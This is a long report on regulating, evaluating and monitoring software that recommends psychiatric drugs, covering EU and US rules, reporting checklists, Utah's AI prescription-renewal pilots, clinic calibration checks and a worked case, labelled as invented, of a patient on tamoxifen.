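The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, has no equivalent of criterion 4, so software that provides information for treatment decisions is a device even if the physician can check every step. It normally falls into class IIa or higher, which means an independent body must assess it before sale. Some software already on the market under the older rules may stay there until the end of 2028 if it meets certain conditions.

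The regulation requires instructions for use that cover the intended purpose, patients and users, the device's performance, and its remaining risks and warnings. It doesn't specifically require the developer to tell physicians which patients' data a model was trained on. That information may be in the technical file, which goes to the assessors. The regulation also requires a public summary of clinical evidence for implants and class III devices, but not for class IIa software.

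The EU's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs independent assessment. The developer will have to tell users the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The developer will also have to give users relevant information about the training data and help them interpret the output. A program that only applies rules written by people, such as a coded guideline, generally does not count as AI under the Act.

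The EU AI Act's disclosure duties don't apply to AI in medical devices yet. The Act as passed in 2024 sets 2 August 2027 as their starting date, and amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 put it back to as late as 2 August 2028. A separate Commission proposal, from December 2025, would stop most of the high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. A European clinic signing a three-year contract now should therefore write the disclosures it wants into the contract.

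The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. That right applies to a separate list of uses, which includes credit scoring and emergency triage but not choosing an antidepressant.

### Reporting standards and model labels

Researchers have written several voluntary standards that fill some of these gaps. TRIPOD+AI, DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI are checklists for reporting different kinds of study. PROBAST+AI is for assessing studies of prediction models. The model facts label, which Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed in 2020, is a one-page summary for clinicians, similar to the label on a medicine.

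| Document | Year | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | How did the researchers build and test this prediction model, and on which patients? |
| PROBAST+AI | 2025 | Are the study's methods and accuracy figures trustworthy, and do they apply to my patients? |
| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | What happened when clinicians first used the system with real patients? |
| CONSORT-AI | 2020 | What exactly did the randomised trial test, and how did people use it? |
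| Model facts label | 2020 | What is this model for, how well does it work, and when should I not use it? |

Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should state which version of the algorithm they tested. A physician offered PETRUSHKA can then check whether the trial tested her version or an earlier one.

DECIDE-AI covers how clinicians actually use a system. Aifred's log of what clinicians opened at each visit is information of this kind.

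PROBAST+AI contains questions about a study's participants, inputs, outcome and analysis. One is whether the researchers tested the model on patients whose data they had used to train it. Checking this would reveal the problem with Aifred's "conservative" estimate of its benefit.

A paper can meet every item on a reporting checklist and still describe a program that no one should buy. Journals often ask for these checklists, but a company that never submits a paper to a journal has no need to complete them. The checklists also come from research mainly on predicting outcomes, so a developer can complete TRIPOD+AI in full without showing that its model helps to choose between drugs. The PATH statement, 2020 guidance on estimating how treatment effects differ between patients, comes closer to addressing that problem.

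A label for antidepressant software would need three items that the standard label lacks: how often the program ranks each drug first, how its choices compared with giving every patient the best single drug, and the smallest difference between two drugs that the data can support. A physician would learn more about the Aifred model from the line "In testing, this program ranked escitalopram first for 98% of patients" than from its AUC of 0.65. If the smallest supported difference is 3 percentage points and the screen shows 46% for one drug and 45% for another, the physician knows to treat them as tied.

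### What no rule obliges a developer to show

None of the American or European rules described here requires those lines. The rules also do not require a randomised trial before this kind of program goes on sale, so a developer may have no evidence that patients do better when physicians use it.

Developers can also keep the patient records and the model's weights private. This is usually reasonable, because the records are confidential and few physicians could do anything with the weights. Withholding the formula that combines symptom relief with side effects is harder to defend. The FDA recommends that developers show the basis of a ranking but doesn't require it, and a developer that prefers not to can submit its software for review as a device. The reviewers may then see a formula that the prescriber doesn't.

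If the software isn't a device, American rules don't oblige the developer to publish tests that went badly. A company could test a model at four hospitals, find that it worked at one, and describe only that hospital in a paper that meets every item on a checklist. The developer also doesn't have to announce that it has retrained the model since the study cited in its brochure. After 28 December, it won't have to disclose who funded the tool, even if it supplies the tool as part of a certified record system. A psychiatrist would want to know if a company that makes one of the antidepressants funded the tool that ranks them.

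## Systems in use and how a clinic monitors them

A clinic that adopts one of these programs usually has to find out for itself how well the program works there. Nobody appears to have publicly reported how patients fare when clinics routinely use a machine-learning model to rank psychiatric drugs.

### What psychiatrists use in late 2026

PETRUSHKA and the Aifred system have the best evidence, since each has had a randomised trial, but their developers don't seem to have published outcomes from ordinary clinics. The George Mason aid has been tested only on simulated patients. Gene panels are used far more widely than these programs, despite disappointing results in large trials.

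Psychiatrists also use general assistants that may or may not suggest drugs. *Blossom Health raises $20 million to bring an AI 'copilot' to psychiatry* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that hundreds of clinicians, who treat more than 10,000 patients, use the company's software. A "copilot" could be anything from a note-taker to a program that proposes a prescription, so a clinic should ask what the software does before buying it. The user numbers don't show whether patients got better.

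OpenEvidence answers clinical questions at the point of care. *Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for its medical board, lists it among the benefits of AI that are available now. A psychiatrist who asks OpenEvidence which antidepressant to try next is using it as a recommender. There is no public count of how often this happens, or public record of how the patients did.

### Utah's renewal pilots

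Utah has the best-documented scheme for checking software of this kind on real patients. The software there renews existing prescriptions and doesn't choose drugs, but the scheme checks it in stages, and a clinic could use similar stages for software that recommends drugs.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three companies with agreements to renew prescriptions: Doctronic, August AI and Legion Health. Doctronic's chatbot started in January 2026 and covers 191 common drugs, some of them psychiatric. Legion, a virtual psychiatric clinic, has an agreement for psychiatric drugs only.

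TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) describes the Legion agreement, signed in mid-March. The agreement covers 13 drugs, including sertraline, duloxetine and mirtazapine, and excludes antipsychotics, lithium, valproate, benzodiazepines and any drug that needs new blood tests or heart monitoring. The software can't start a drug or change a dose. Patients must be stable, with no recent dose change and no psychiatric admission in the past year. If the chatbot finds suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy, severe side effects or worsening symptoms, it must pass the case to a clinician.

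The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives the stages of checking in its summary of the agreement. The last column follows from the thresholds.

| Stage | Check | Agreement required | Disagreements allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 250 requests | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Above 98% | 4 |
| Next 1,000 requests | Afterwards | Above 99% | 9 |
| All later requests | Random samples every month, and audits after incidents | – | – |

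That summary says a licensed physician checks the first 250. A later page from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, and TechRepublic's account both say a licensed clinician does, a term that could also include nurse practitioners.

Legion's pilot doesn't seem to have begun. *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 2 December that the company plans to launch it by the end of the year. An earlier Fox News report, *AI chatbots refilling psych meds sparks debate*, described the system as if it were already renewing prescriptions. The only results so far come from Doctronic.

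Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives figures for the pilot's first five months. The chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the reviewer asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Reviewers thought the chatbot was overcautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew and escalated on clinical grounds.

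The 97% figure comes from a generous count. Only cases in which the first physician had doubts got a second review, so that review could only raise the score. Nobody rechecked the other 91% to see whether a second physician would have doubted some of them. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

If Legion's reviewers agree with its software as often as Doctronic's first reviewers did, Legion will miss its 98% threshold by a wide margin. The result depends heavily on whether an unnecessary escalation counts as a disagreement. If it does, a system can fail because it is cautious; otherwise, a system could pass by escalating every case that is at all difficult, which would be safe but wouldn't save clinicians much work.

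### Objections and the state's reply

Psychiatrists have objected to both the software and the idea of automatic renewal. Futurism's *Startup Approved to Let AI System Prescribe Psychiatric Medication* reports that Brent Kious of the University of Utah fears it could add to an "epidemic of over-treatment". John Torous of Harvard Medical School thinks these drugs need more active management, and advises patients to keep seeing a human clinician. Quick renewal makes it easier to stay on a drug than to ask whether it is still needed.

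Kious also points out that the chatbot relies on what patients report. They may not recognise a side effect, or may give the answers that get them the refill. He doubts that the pilot will improve access much, because patients must already be stable and in care to qualify. The state argues that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care, and that automating routine renewals frees clinicians for sicker patients. That may help a little, but it doesn't directly help people who can't get a first appointment.

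In Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), David Nau of Ohio Northern University says that a patient's usual prescriber wouldn't know about a Doctronic renewal without actively looking for it. A psychiatrist could therefore assume that a patient who missed two appointments had run out of sertraline, when she had renewed it through Doctronic and kept taking it.

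In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who renew without reassessment may stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argues that the pilot was already safe because a physician approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It adds that the software asks about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. This is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's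 concern about later phases, when most patients will get their drug without a physician looking at the case first.

The board now has a working group that reviews proposals, and the state has raised the threshold for Doctronic to move to the second phase. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug on its list. Now it needs 250 for each group of medicines. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania calls the state's approach a flawed playbook in the subtitle of *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), but he isn't against AI prescribing. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), he and other experts say it should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

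### What staged checking detects and misses

Checking the first 250 requests is a good way to find common errors before they reach a patient. If reviewers would disagree with 3% of the software's decisions in the long run, the software has only about a 13% chance of getting through the first stage with four or fewer disagreements. If they would disagree with 1%, the chance is 89%.

Rare errors are harder to find. If the software overlooks signs of mania in one renewal in 1,000, the chance that this happens at least once is 22% in the first 250 requests and 71% over all 1,250. After that, reviewers check only a sample of cases. If five of a month's cases contain a serious error and reviewers look at a tenth of that month's cases, they have a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five.

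An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight, so missing a manic episode costs the software no more than a quibble about a 60-day supply. Utah's agreement with Nolla Health, whose software diagnoses acne and prescribes creams for it, handles this better. To move to lighter checking, Nolla needs 95% agreement and must not have missed a single "hard stop", meaning a fact that should always halt the automatic process. (Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that the state added three health pilots in October. None of those described in the office's FAQ lets software choose a psychiatric drug.)

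The biggest gap in the monitoring is that Doctronic's reviewers judged renewals on the information the chatbot had gathered. If a patient hides her suicidal thoughts from the chatbot, the software renews the drug, the reviewer approves, and the case is recorded as agreement. To check for this, a clinician would need to interview a random sample of patients without having seen the chatbot's notes.

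Agreement between the software and the reviewer also doesn't show whether treatment is adequate, a concern the medical board raised. For example, a woman who has taken the same dose of sertraline for two years might be stable, with no side effects and a PHQ-9 score of 8. The software would renew her prescription and the reviewer would agree. But she isn't in remission, and a psychiatrist who saw her might have suggested a higher dose. A busy doctor renewing the prescription between appointments may not suggest it either. The pilots have no comparison group, so they can't show whether their patients do better or worse than patients with ordinary refills.

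Agreement with clinicians is an even weaker test for a program that ranks drugs, because experts often disagree about which drug is best, so a clinic has to look at its patients' outcomes.

### Running a recommender silently

The safest way to start is to run the program on real patients without showing its output to the people treating them. The clinic saves each ranking and its predicted outcomes, physicians prescribe as usual, and someone later compares the saved output with what the physicians prescribed.

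The first checks don't require data on patient outcomes. A pharmacist can review 50 saved cases in an afternoon, count how often the program had an incomplete medication list and how often it ranked a contraindicated drug first, and see whether it recommended the same drug for nearly everyone. If nine of the 50 lists omitted ibuprofen that the patient was taking, the clinic has a problem with its data feed that the developer's accuracy figures would not have revealed.

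The program has to run on the facts available when the physician prescribes. If it runs at the end of the month on the updated record, it may use a diagnosis or a blood test that the physician didn't have, which would make it look better than it is. The clinic should also record the software version. Some programs can't run entirely in the background. PETRUSHKA, for instance, needs the patient to choose which side effects to avoid, and that question may change what she asks her doctor for.

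After eight weeks, the clinic can compare each patient's outcome with the program's prediction for the drug the patient took. It can't observe how patients who took a different drug would have done on the one the program ranked first. Comparing patients who took the top-ranked drug with those who didn't is subject to confounding by indication. Silent running also can't show how physicians will react to the recommendations once they see them.

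### A calibration check

Suppose the program gave 100 patients a 40% chance of remission on the drug they took, and symptom scores for all 100 at eight weeks show that 28 remitted. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about 40 would have remitted.

With 100 patients, the observed rate is uncertain:

- Standard error: √(0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 100) = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points
- 95% confidence interval: 28 ± 1.96 × 4.5, or about 19% to 37%

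The interval doesn't include 40%. If the true rate were 40%, chance would produce a gap of 12 points or more, in either direction, less than 2% of the time. The forecast is therefore probably too optimistic for these patients, by 3 to 21 points. The clinic would need about 310 patients to narrow the margin to 5 points either way.

This result is for one group of patients. If the clinic had checked five groups and picked out the worst, a gap like this would turn up by chance nearly one time in ten. Few clinics will have 100 patients with exactly the same forecast, so most would group patients with forecasts between, say, 35% and 45% and compare the group's remission rate with its average forecast.

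If a clinic's remission rate differs from the model's forecast, the clinic should first check that it measured remission the same way the developer did. If the model predicts remission on the Hamilton scale after 12 weeks and the clinic used the PHQ-9 after eight, the different measures may explain some of the gap. If the definitions match, physicians should stop quoting the 40% forecast to patients.

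The ranking may still be right, because if every drug's forecast is too high by a similar amount, correcting them all leaves the order unchanged. One common correction multiplies all forecast odds by the ratio of observed odds to forecast odds. Here the observed odds are 0.28 ÷ 0.72 = 0.39 and the forecast odds are 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67, so the clinic multiplies by 0.58. A forecast of 50% becomes 37% and one of 30% becomes 20%. It would be rash to correct all forecasts based on a single group, because the model may be accurate for patients with better or worse prospects.

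### Patients without a follow-up score

The example assumed that every patient came back. In psychiatry many don't, often for reasons related to their condition. Patients who feel well may see no point in another appointment, and those who are worse may be unable to face one or may be in another hospital.

Suppose the program gave 140 patients a 40% forecast, and the 100 above are those with a score at eight weeks. If none of the other 40 remitted, the true rate is 28 of 140, or 20%. If all of them did, it is 68 of 140, or 49%. The forecast is exactly right only if 28 of the missing 40 remitted. That seems like a lot, but the clinic can't rule out that the missing patients differ from those who returned.

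The best remedy is to telephone a random sample of the missing patients and try hard to reach everyone in it. If the clinic calls 20 and finds nine in remission, it can estimate 18 remissions among the 40 missing patients. The total is then 46 of 140, or 33%, with a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 42%. This interval includes 40%, so the evidence of a fault, which was fairly clear before the calls, now supports only a suspicion.

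A clinic that records a PHQ-9 only when a patient comes in will collect most of its scores from people who still need help. Sending everyone the questionnaire at week eight avoids this.

### Logging overrides

Once physicians can see the recommendations, the clinic should record the program's first choice, the drug the physician prescribed, and the reason for any difference. A short list of reasons is enough: a drug interaction, an earlier failure of the drug, the patient's preference, cost, a missing or wrong fact, or disagreement with the recommendation. If recording the reason takes more than a few seconds, physicians will click whichever one is at the top.

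The reasons physicians give for overriding the program are more useful than the override rate alone. If physicians never override it, its recommendations may be excellent, or the physicians may have stopped thinking about them. But if a third of overrides are made because the recommended drug had already failed for the patient, for example, the program probably isn't getting patients' treatment history, and the clinic can warn everyone that week.

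An override log contains only the errors that somebody noticed, so the clinic also needs to review a random sample of the recommendations that physicians accepted, ideally with a reviewer who chooses a drug before seeing the program's choice. The clinic shouldn't judge the program by whether patients did better when physicians followed it, because physicians probably override more often for complicated patients, who would do worse on any drug.

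### Why performance changes after adoption

A program that passes these checks may fail them months later, even if the model hasn't changed. One reason is that the clinic's patients change. For example, a clinic might start taking referrals of people for whom two antidepressants have already failed. STAR*D found that such patients are less likely to remit. The Aifred model doesn't account for earlier treatment, so it would overestimate their chance of remission, and its calibration would get worse.

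The trials behind the Aifred model ended in 2016, so the model can't rank antidepressants that came out later. Its list may become less useful even if the forecasts for older drugs remain accurate, and a calibration check won't detect that loss of usefulness.

Software updates are easier to deal with if the clinic knows about them. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing how often it had been overcautious. That may be sensible, but the agreement figures from the first five months describe the system before the change. A clinic can save 50 cases and rerun them after every update. If the first-ranked drug changes in 15 of them, the clinic should go back to running the software silently until it knows why.

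The hardest changes to interpret are those caused by the program's own advice. Suppose a program estimates that each of 100 patients has a 40% chance of stopping their drug within eight weeks. A nurse sees the forecast and phones each of them in the second week, and only 28 stop. The numbers are the same as in the calibration check, but here the gap may exist because the forecast prompted calls that kept patients on their drug. If the developer then retrains the model on these records without including the calls, it will predict a lower risk for similar patients. The nurse will no longer get a warning about them, and more of them will stop.

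Following a program's recommendations can also leave a clinic without the data it needs to check them. If a program ranks escitalopram first for almost everyone and physicians follow it, the clinic will soon have plenty of results for escitalopram but hardly any for the other drugs, so it won't be able to tell whether the program's forecasts for those drugs are still right.

More frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. A clinic that tests calibration every month and reacts to any result with P below 0.05 has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the program is perfectly calibrated. It is better to decide beforehand how large a gap between predicted and observed outcomes would matter, check every few months, and name someone with the authority to switch the program off.

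A small practice can't do all of this. With 30 patients a year and a remission rate of 28%, the margin of error is 16 points either way, which is too wide to detect any but a very large error in the software's predictions. The practice could pool its results with others that use the same version, or leave calibration checks to larger clinics and concentrate on missing inputs, contraindicated suggestions and overrides, where even one case can reveal a fault.

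## Auditing one recommendation: a worked case

A practice too small to monitor a program statistically can still check each recommendation before acting on it. In the case below, the evidence about the drugs is real, but the patient, the program, and the program's documents and figures are invented.

A psychiatrist sees a 46-year-old woman in her third episode of depression. Her PHQ-9 score is 17, which is moderately severe. Earlier in this episode she took 150 mg of sertraline a day for ten weeks, and her score fell only from 18 to 15 before rising again. She has taken tamoxifen since her surgery for breast cancer two years ago. She also mentions a time in her twenties when she hardly slept for several days and felt unstoppable. That may have been hypomania, a milder form of mania.

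The program estimates her chance of remission after eight weeks at 34% on paroxetine, 33% on venlafaxine and 31% on vortioxetine, so it ranks paroxetine first.

### Documents to request before any use

The psychiatrist needs several documents to check this list. His clinic should have requested them before anyone used the program, because no disclosure rule guarantees that the developer will supply them.

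| Document | What an adequate answer contains | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Diagnosis, age range, stage of treatment, and which patients to exclude | Stop: do not use the program |
| List of inputs | Every fact the program uses, where it comes from, and what happens when a field is blank | Stop |
| Version record | A version number and date on the screen, and notice before each update | Stop |
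| Privacy agreement | A signed contract covering patient data | Stop |
| Safety checks | Whether the program checks interactions and contraindications, and against which source | Run a separate interaction check for every patient |
| Data summary | Number of patients on each drug, with years, countries and exclusions | Lower trust: use the list only as a reminder of options |
| Outcome and weights | The scale, cutoff and week, and the formula behind the ranking | Lower trust: ignore the order |
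| Validation report | Calibration, and a comparison with giving everyone the best single drug, in patients from new places | Lower trust: do not quote the percentages to patients |
| Margin of error | The smallest difference between two drugs that the data can support | Lower trust: treat gaps of less than 5 points as ties |
| Trial results | A randomised trial, with the version tested | Lower trust: assume no proven benefit |
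| Funding | Who paid for the program, including any drug company | Lower trust: check how often the sponsor's drug comes first |

The psychiatrist should not use the program if the absence of a document could hide a danger to a particular patient. Without the list of inputs, for example, the psychiatrist can't tell whether the program takes tamoxifen into account. Without a version number, nobody can later work out which version of the program gave the advice. The privacy agreement is a legal matter. The American Psychiatric Association's *The Basics of Augmented Intelligence* tells members who put health information into an AI product to have a contract with the vendor that complies with HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

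The other gaps matter less because the drugs at the top of such a list are usually all reasonable. If the data summary is missing, the psychiatrist may prescribe the second-best of several good drugs. Still, a program with five or six of these gaps is hardly worth using.

### The intended population

According to its developer, the program is for adults with major depression who are starting or changing a single antidepressant. It is not for people with bipolar disorder, so the physician has to check the possible hypomania first. In a hypomanic episode, a person's mood and energy are unusually high for at least four days in a row. She may need little sleep, and other people notice the change, but it doesn't seriously disrupt her life. Someone who has had both hypomania and major depression has bipolar II disorder, and the program's forecasts wouldn't apply to her.

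An antidepressant might also set off mania or hypomania. *Antidepressant Use and Risk of Manic Episodes in Children and Adolescents* cites estimates that 3% to 10% of adults with bipolar disorder switch to mania shortly after starting an antidepressant. The risk is lower in people diagnosed with ordinary depression. The American paroxetine label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, gives a rate of about 1% in trials of these patients, compared with 0.3% on placebo.

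If the psychiatrist thinks there is a 30% chance that this woman has bipolar disorder, he can combine these figures:

- Low estimate: 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.6%
- High estimate: 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7%

Studies of health records don't settle how much of this risk comes from the drug. *Risk of Switch to Mania/Hypomania in Bipolar Depressive Patients Treated with Antidepressants* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 122,843 patients. Among matched patients, those on antidepressants switched to mania or hypomania about as often as the others (hazard ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.13). But all these patients had a bipolar diagnosis, and about half of those on antidepressants also took a mood stabiliser, while 70% took an antipsychotic. A woman with unrecognised bipolar disorder would probably take the antidepressant alone.

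*Do antidepressants increase the risk of mania and bipolar disorder* is closer to her situation, because it covers patients diagnosed with ordinary depression. In that study, antidepressants were associated with 11% to 47% higher rates of later mania or bipolar disorder. Confounding by indication could explain some of this, since doctors may have prescribed more to patients who were already less stable.

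The added risk is probably a few percentage points at most. But someone can lose her job or her marriage because of a manic episode, and asking about past episodes takes ten minutes. The FDA tells prescribers in the label to ask about a personal or family history of bipolar disorder before starting any antidepressant. The psychiatrist asks, and the patient knows of no relative with the disorder. She can't remember how long the sleepless period lasted, but her sister lived with her at the time. He decides to speak to the sister before starting anything.

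Another, less serious mismatch is that nearly all the patients in the program's data were starting their first drug for the episode, while this woman has already tried sertraline. Remission was less common at STAR*D's second step than at its first, so all three forecasts are probably somewhat too high for her. This is a reason to distrust the percentages, but it doesn't show that the order is wrong.

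### The inputs

The screen lists her age, sex, PHQ-9 answers, number of episodes and earlier sertraline treatment. It shows "none" under current medicines. Her oncologist prescribes the tamoxifen at another hospital, whose records don't reach the clinic's system, and the program displays an empty field as "none".

The psychiatrist adds tamoxifen and runs the program again, but the recommendations don't change. According to the developer's list of inputs, this is because the forecasts use only psychiatric medicines and the program doesn't check for drug interactions. Without that document, he might have taken the unchanged recommendations as a sign that paroxetine was safe with tamoxifen.

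Real programs can have the same gap. The predictors Ostinelli and colleagues list for PETRUSHKA include hormone replacement therapy and oral contraceptives, but not tamoxifen. The clinician would have to think of the interaction and exclude paroxetine by hand.

Her PHQ-9 score is also doubtful. She scored the maximum of 3 on both sleep and tiredness, and she says that hot flashes wake her several times a night. Hot flashes are a common side effect of tamoxifen. *Assessing Practice Patterns of Antidepressant Medication and Tamoxifen Use* (Lopetegui‐Lia, Murray and colleagues, 2026) reports them in 40% of 405 patients. Some of those six points may therefore come from her cancer treatment rather than depression.

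### Paroxetine and tamoxifen

Tamoxifen works largely through endoxifen, which the body makes from it using CYP2D6, one of the liver enzymes in the genetic panels. Paroxetine blocks that enzyme. *The Impact of CYP2D6 Genotyping on Tamoxifen Treatment* describes research in which paroxetine lowered endoxifen in people with a normal enzyme to about the level found in genetic poor metabolisers.

It is less clear whether more women die or relapse as a result. *Association between genetic polymorphisms in cytochrome P450 enzymes and survivals in women* cites a study by Kelly and colleagues in which women who took paroxetine with tamoxifen were more likely to die of breast cancer, and the risk rose the longer they took the two together. Other studies found no such effect.

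The newest evidence offers only limited reassurance. *Concurrent Antidepressant Use and Metastasis Risk Among Women Receiving Tamoxifen* (Elshafie, Zuber and colleagues, 2026) reports about the same risk of metastasis with an antidepressant as without one among 14,771 women (hazard ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.21). But only 427 women took strong CYP2D6 inhibitors alone. Their hazard ratio was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.92), which taken literally would mean that drugs like paroxetine prevent most metastases. The interval is so wide that this group probably had only about five metastases, so chance or differences between the patients are likelier explanations. Women on antidepressants typically took them together with tamoxifen for eight months, while many patients take tamoxifen for five years or more.

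The psychiatrist can avoid the interaction by choosing another drug, so he doesn't have to settle this dispute. But he needs to know which drugs don't have it, and the two 2026 papers classify some drugs differently.

| Drug | CYP2D6 inhibition in Lopetegui‐Lia and colleagues | CYP2D6 inhibition in Elshafie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine, fluoxetine, bupropion | Strong or moderate | Strong |
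| Duloxetine | Strong or moderate | Moderate |
| Sertraline, escitalopram, citalopram | Weak | Moderate |
| Venlafaxine, vortioxetine | None identified | Weak |
| Mirtazapine | None identified | Not listed |

Venlafaxine and vortioxetine are in the lowest category in both papers. Escitalopram, which many psychiatrists would otherwise try next, is harder to place.

Prescribers often keep patients on the interacting drug when they start tamoxifen. Of the 90 patients in Lopetegui‐Lia and colleagues' study who were taking a strong or moderate inhibitor before their cancer diagnosis, 49 stayed on it while taking tamoxifen. Some of their doctors may have had good reasons, but a program that ranks paroxetine first without a warning will make the combination more common.

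### The data behind each forecast

The developer's data summary lists 1,480 patients on paroxetine, 960 on venlafaxine and 150 on vortioxetine. If the forecasts were simple remission rates in these groups, their margins of error would be:

| Drug | Forecast | Patients | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine | 34% | 1,480 | ±2.4 points |
| Venlafaxine | 33% | 960 | ±3.0 points |
| Vortioxetine | 31% | 150 | ±7.4 points |

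The real margins of error are wider, because few of these patients closely resemble this woman. The data on paroxetine and venlafaxine are adequate, but older drugs tend to have more data whether or not they are better. The vortioxetine forecast is so uncertain that the drug could easily belong at the top of the list.

The forecasts for paroxetine and venlafaxine differ by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Those for paroxetine and vortioxetine differ by 3 points, with a margin of about 8. The program displays a ranking, but the three drugs are in effect tied. Researchers would need about 3,800 patients on each drug to detect a true difference between 34% and 31% with 80% power, and about 35,000 on each to detect one between 34% and 33%.

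Even if the differences were exactly right, they would have little effect on patients. About 33 women would have to take paroxetine instead of vortioxetine for one more to recover, and all 33 would be taking a drug that may make their tamoxifen less effective.

The clinic has to work out the margins only once for each version of the program. It can keep them on a single page, so the psychiatrist can see at a glance that a gap of 3 points means very little.

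### Changing one input or one weight

To see how much the doubtful PHQ-9 answers matter, the psychiatrist lowers the scores for sleep and tiredness from 3 to 1 each. The patient's total falls to 13, and the forecasts become 38% for paroxetine, 39% for venlafaxine and 36% for vortioxetine, so venlafaxine now ranks first. The new scores aren't necessarily right, but they show that the effect of a few hot flashes on her answers could change which drug ranks first.

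He also changes an outcome weight. By default the program ranks drugs by remission alone, but it can give a weight of w to the chance of avoiding sexual problems, which she says matters to her. The program puts that chance at 70% on paroxetine, 78% on venlafaxine and 90% on vortioxetine. The value of a drug is then

value = (1 − w) × chance of remission + w × chance of avoiding sexual problems

At w = 0.2, the values are 0.412 for paroxetine, 0.420 for venlafaxine and 0.428 for vortioxetine, so the order reverses. Paroxetine ranks first only when w is below 0.11, which means the patient cares very little about this side effect. Venlafaxine ranks first between 0.11 and 0.14, and vortioxetine ranks first above 0.14.

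If paroxetine had kept a clear lead after both changes, the psychiatrist would have had more reason to take the ranking seriously, though the interaction would still count against the drug. If the tool were a language model, he would also need to repeat the question.

### What the psychiatrist knows about her

The tamoxifen and the possible hypomania are the most important facts missing from the forecasts, but the psychiatrist knows others. The patient often forgets her tablets at weekends, and withdrawal symptoms from missed doses of paroxetine or venlafaxine could make her feel ill on Mondays. Her blood pressure was high at her last two visits, and Lam and colleagues warn that drugs in venlafaxine's class can raise it further.

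But doctors also prescribe drugs of this class for hot flashes, and venlafaxine was the most common antidepressant among the women in Elshafie and colleagues' study. If venlafaxine helped her sleep through the night, that could matter more to her than a slightly better forecast. It remains a reasonable choice if she can remember to take her tablets and someone checks her blood pressure.

He also calls her oncologist to ask how long she will take tamoxifen. More than a quarter of Lopetegui‐Lia and colleagues' patients later changed to an aromatase inhibitor, a different type of hormone treatment for breast cancer, and a change like that could remove the interaction. Her oncologist plans at least three more years of tamoxifen.

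### The guideline and the drug label

The Canadian guideline partly supports the program. Lam and colleagues rate paroxetine as a first-line drug and include it among the eight with evidence of a better response. For a woman with no other medicines and no hint of hypomania, paroxetine would be a defensible choice, as would the other two drugs. But Lam and colleagues also identify paroxetine as a potent CYP2D6 inhibitor with clinically relevant interactions. Vortioxetine is among the same eight drugs and is one of only three with an advantage when they consider effectiveness and dropout together. This helps make up for the program's limited data on vortioxetine.

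The guideline also covers treatments that the program leaves out. Lam and colleagues report that medication and psychotherapy work better together than either alone, so a list of only drugs may omit the most useful addition to her treatment.

In the paroxetine label, FDA addresses tamoxifen more directly. It acknowledges that the studies conflict but says prescribers should consider an antidepressant with little or no CYP2D6 inhibition. This is a warning, not a contraindication. A woman who had recovered on paroxetine before and relapsed on everything else might reasonably take it again if her oncologist agreed, but this patient has no such history.

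### Responsibility for following or overriding the advice

The psychiatrist remains responsible whichever drug he chooses. The American Psychiatric Association advises its members that physicians can be liable if they rely on AI for a treatment decision and the patient is harmed. It presents this as general information, not as legal advice or its official position.

The American Psychiatric Association's *Position Statement on the Role of Augmented Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (2024) gives developers some responsibility too. It says that AI systems should incorporate evidence-based practices and standards of care, and that developers should be liable for injuries caused by their failure to do this. Recommending paroxetine for a woman on tamoxifen without a warning looks like such a failure. But a position statement isn't law, and a developer could reply that its documents told the clinic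 to check interactions separately.

The FDA exemption from device regulation also leaves the decision with the physician. A developer whose program is exempt can argue that it never meant the psychiatrist to rely on the ranking.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has focused on what physicians should be able to see. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that in June AMA delegates adopted a policy of working with developers, regulators and others on standards for evidence, validation and explanations in clinical decision support. Under an earlier AMA policy, an independent body should judge whether an algorithm is explainable, and an explanation can't replace other evidence that a tool is safe and effective.

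The Royal College of Psychiatrists in Britain doesn't appear to have published a comparable statement on responsibility. In *Artificial intelligence and psychiatry*, the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Psychiatrists (RANZCP) holds clinicians responsible for making sure their practice is safe and ethical.

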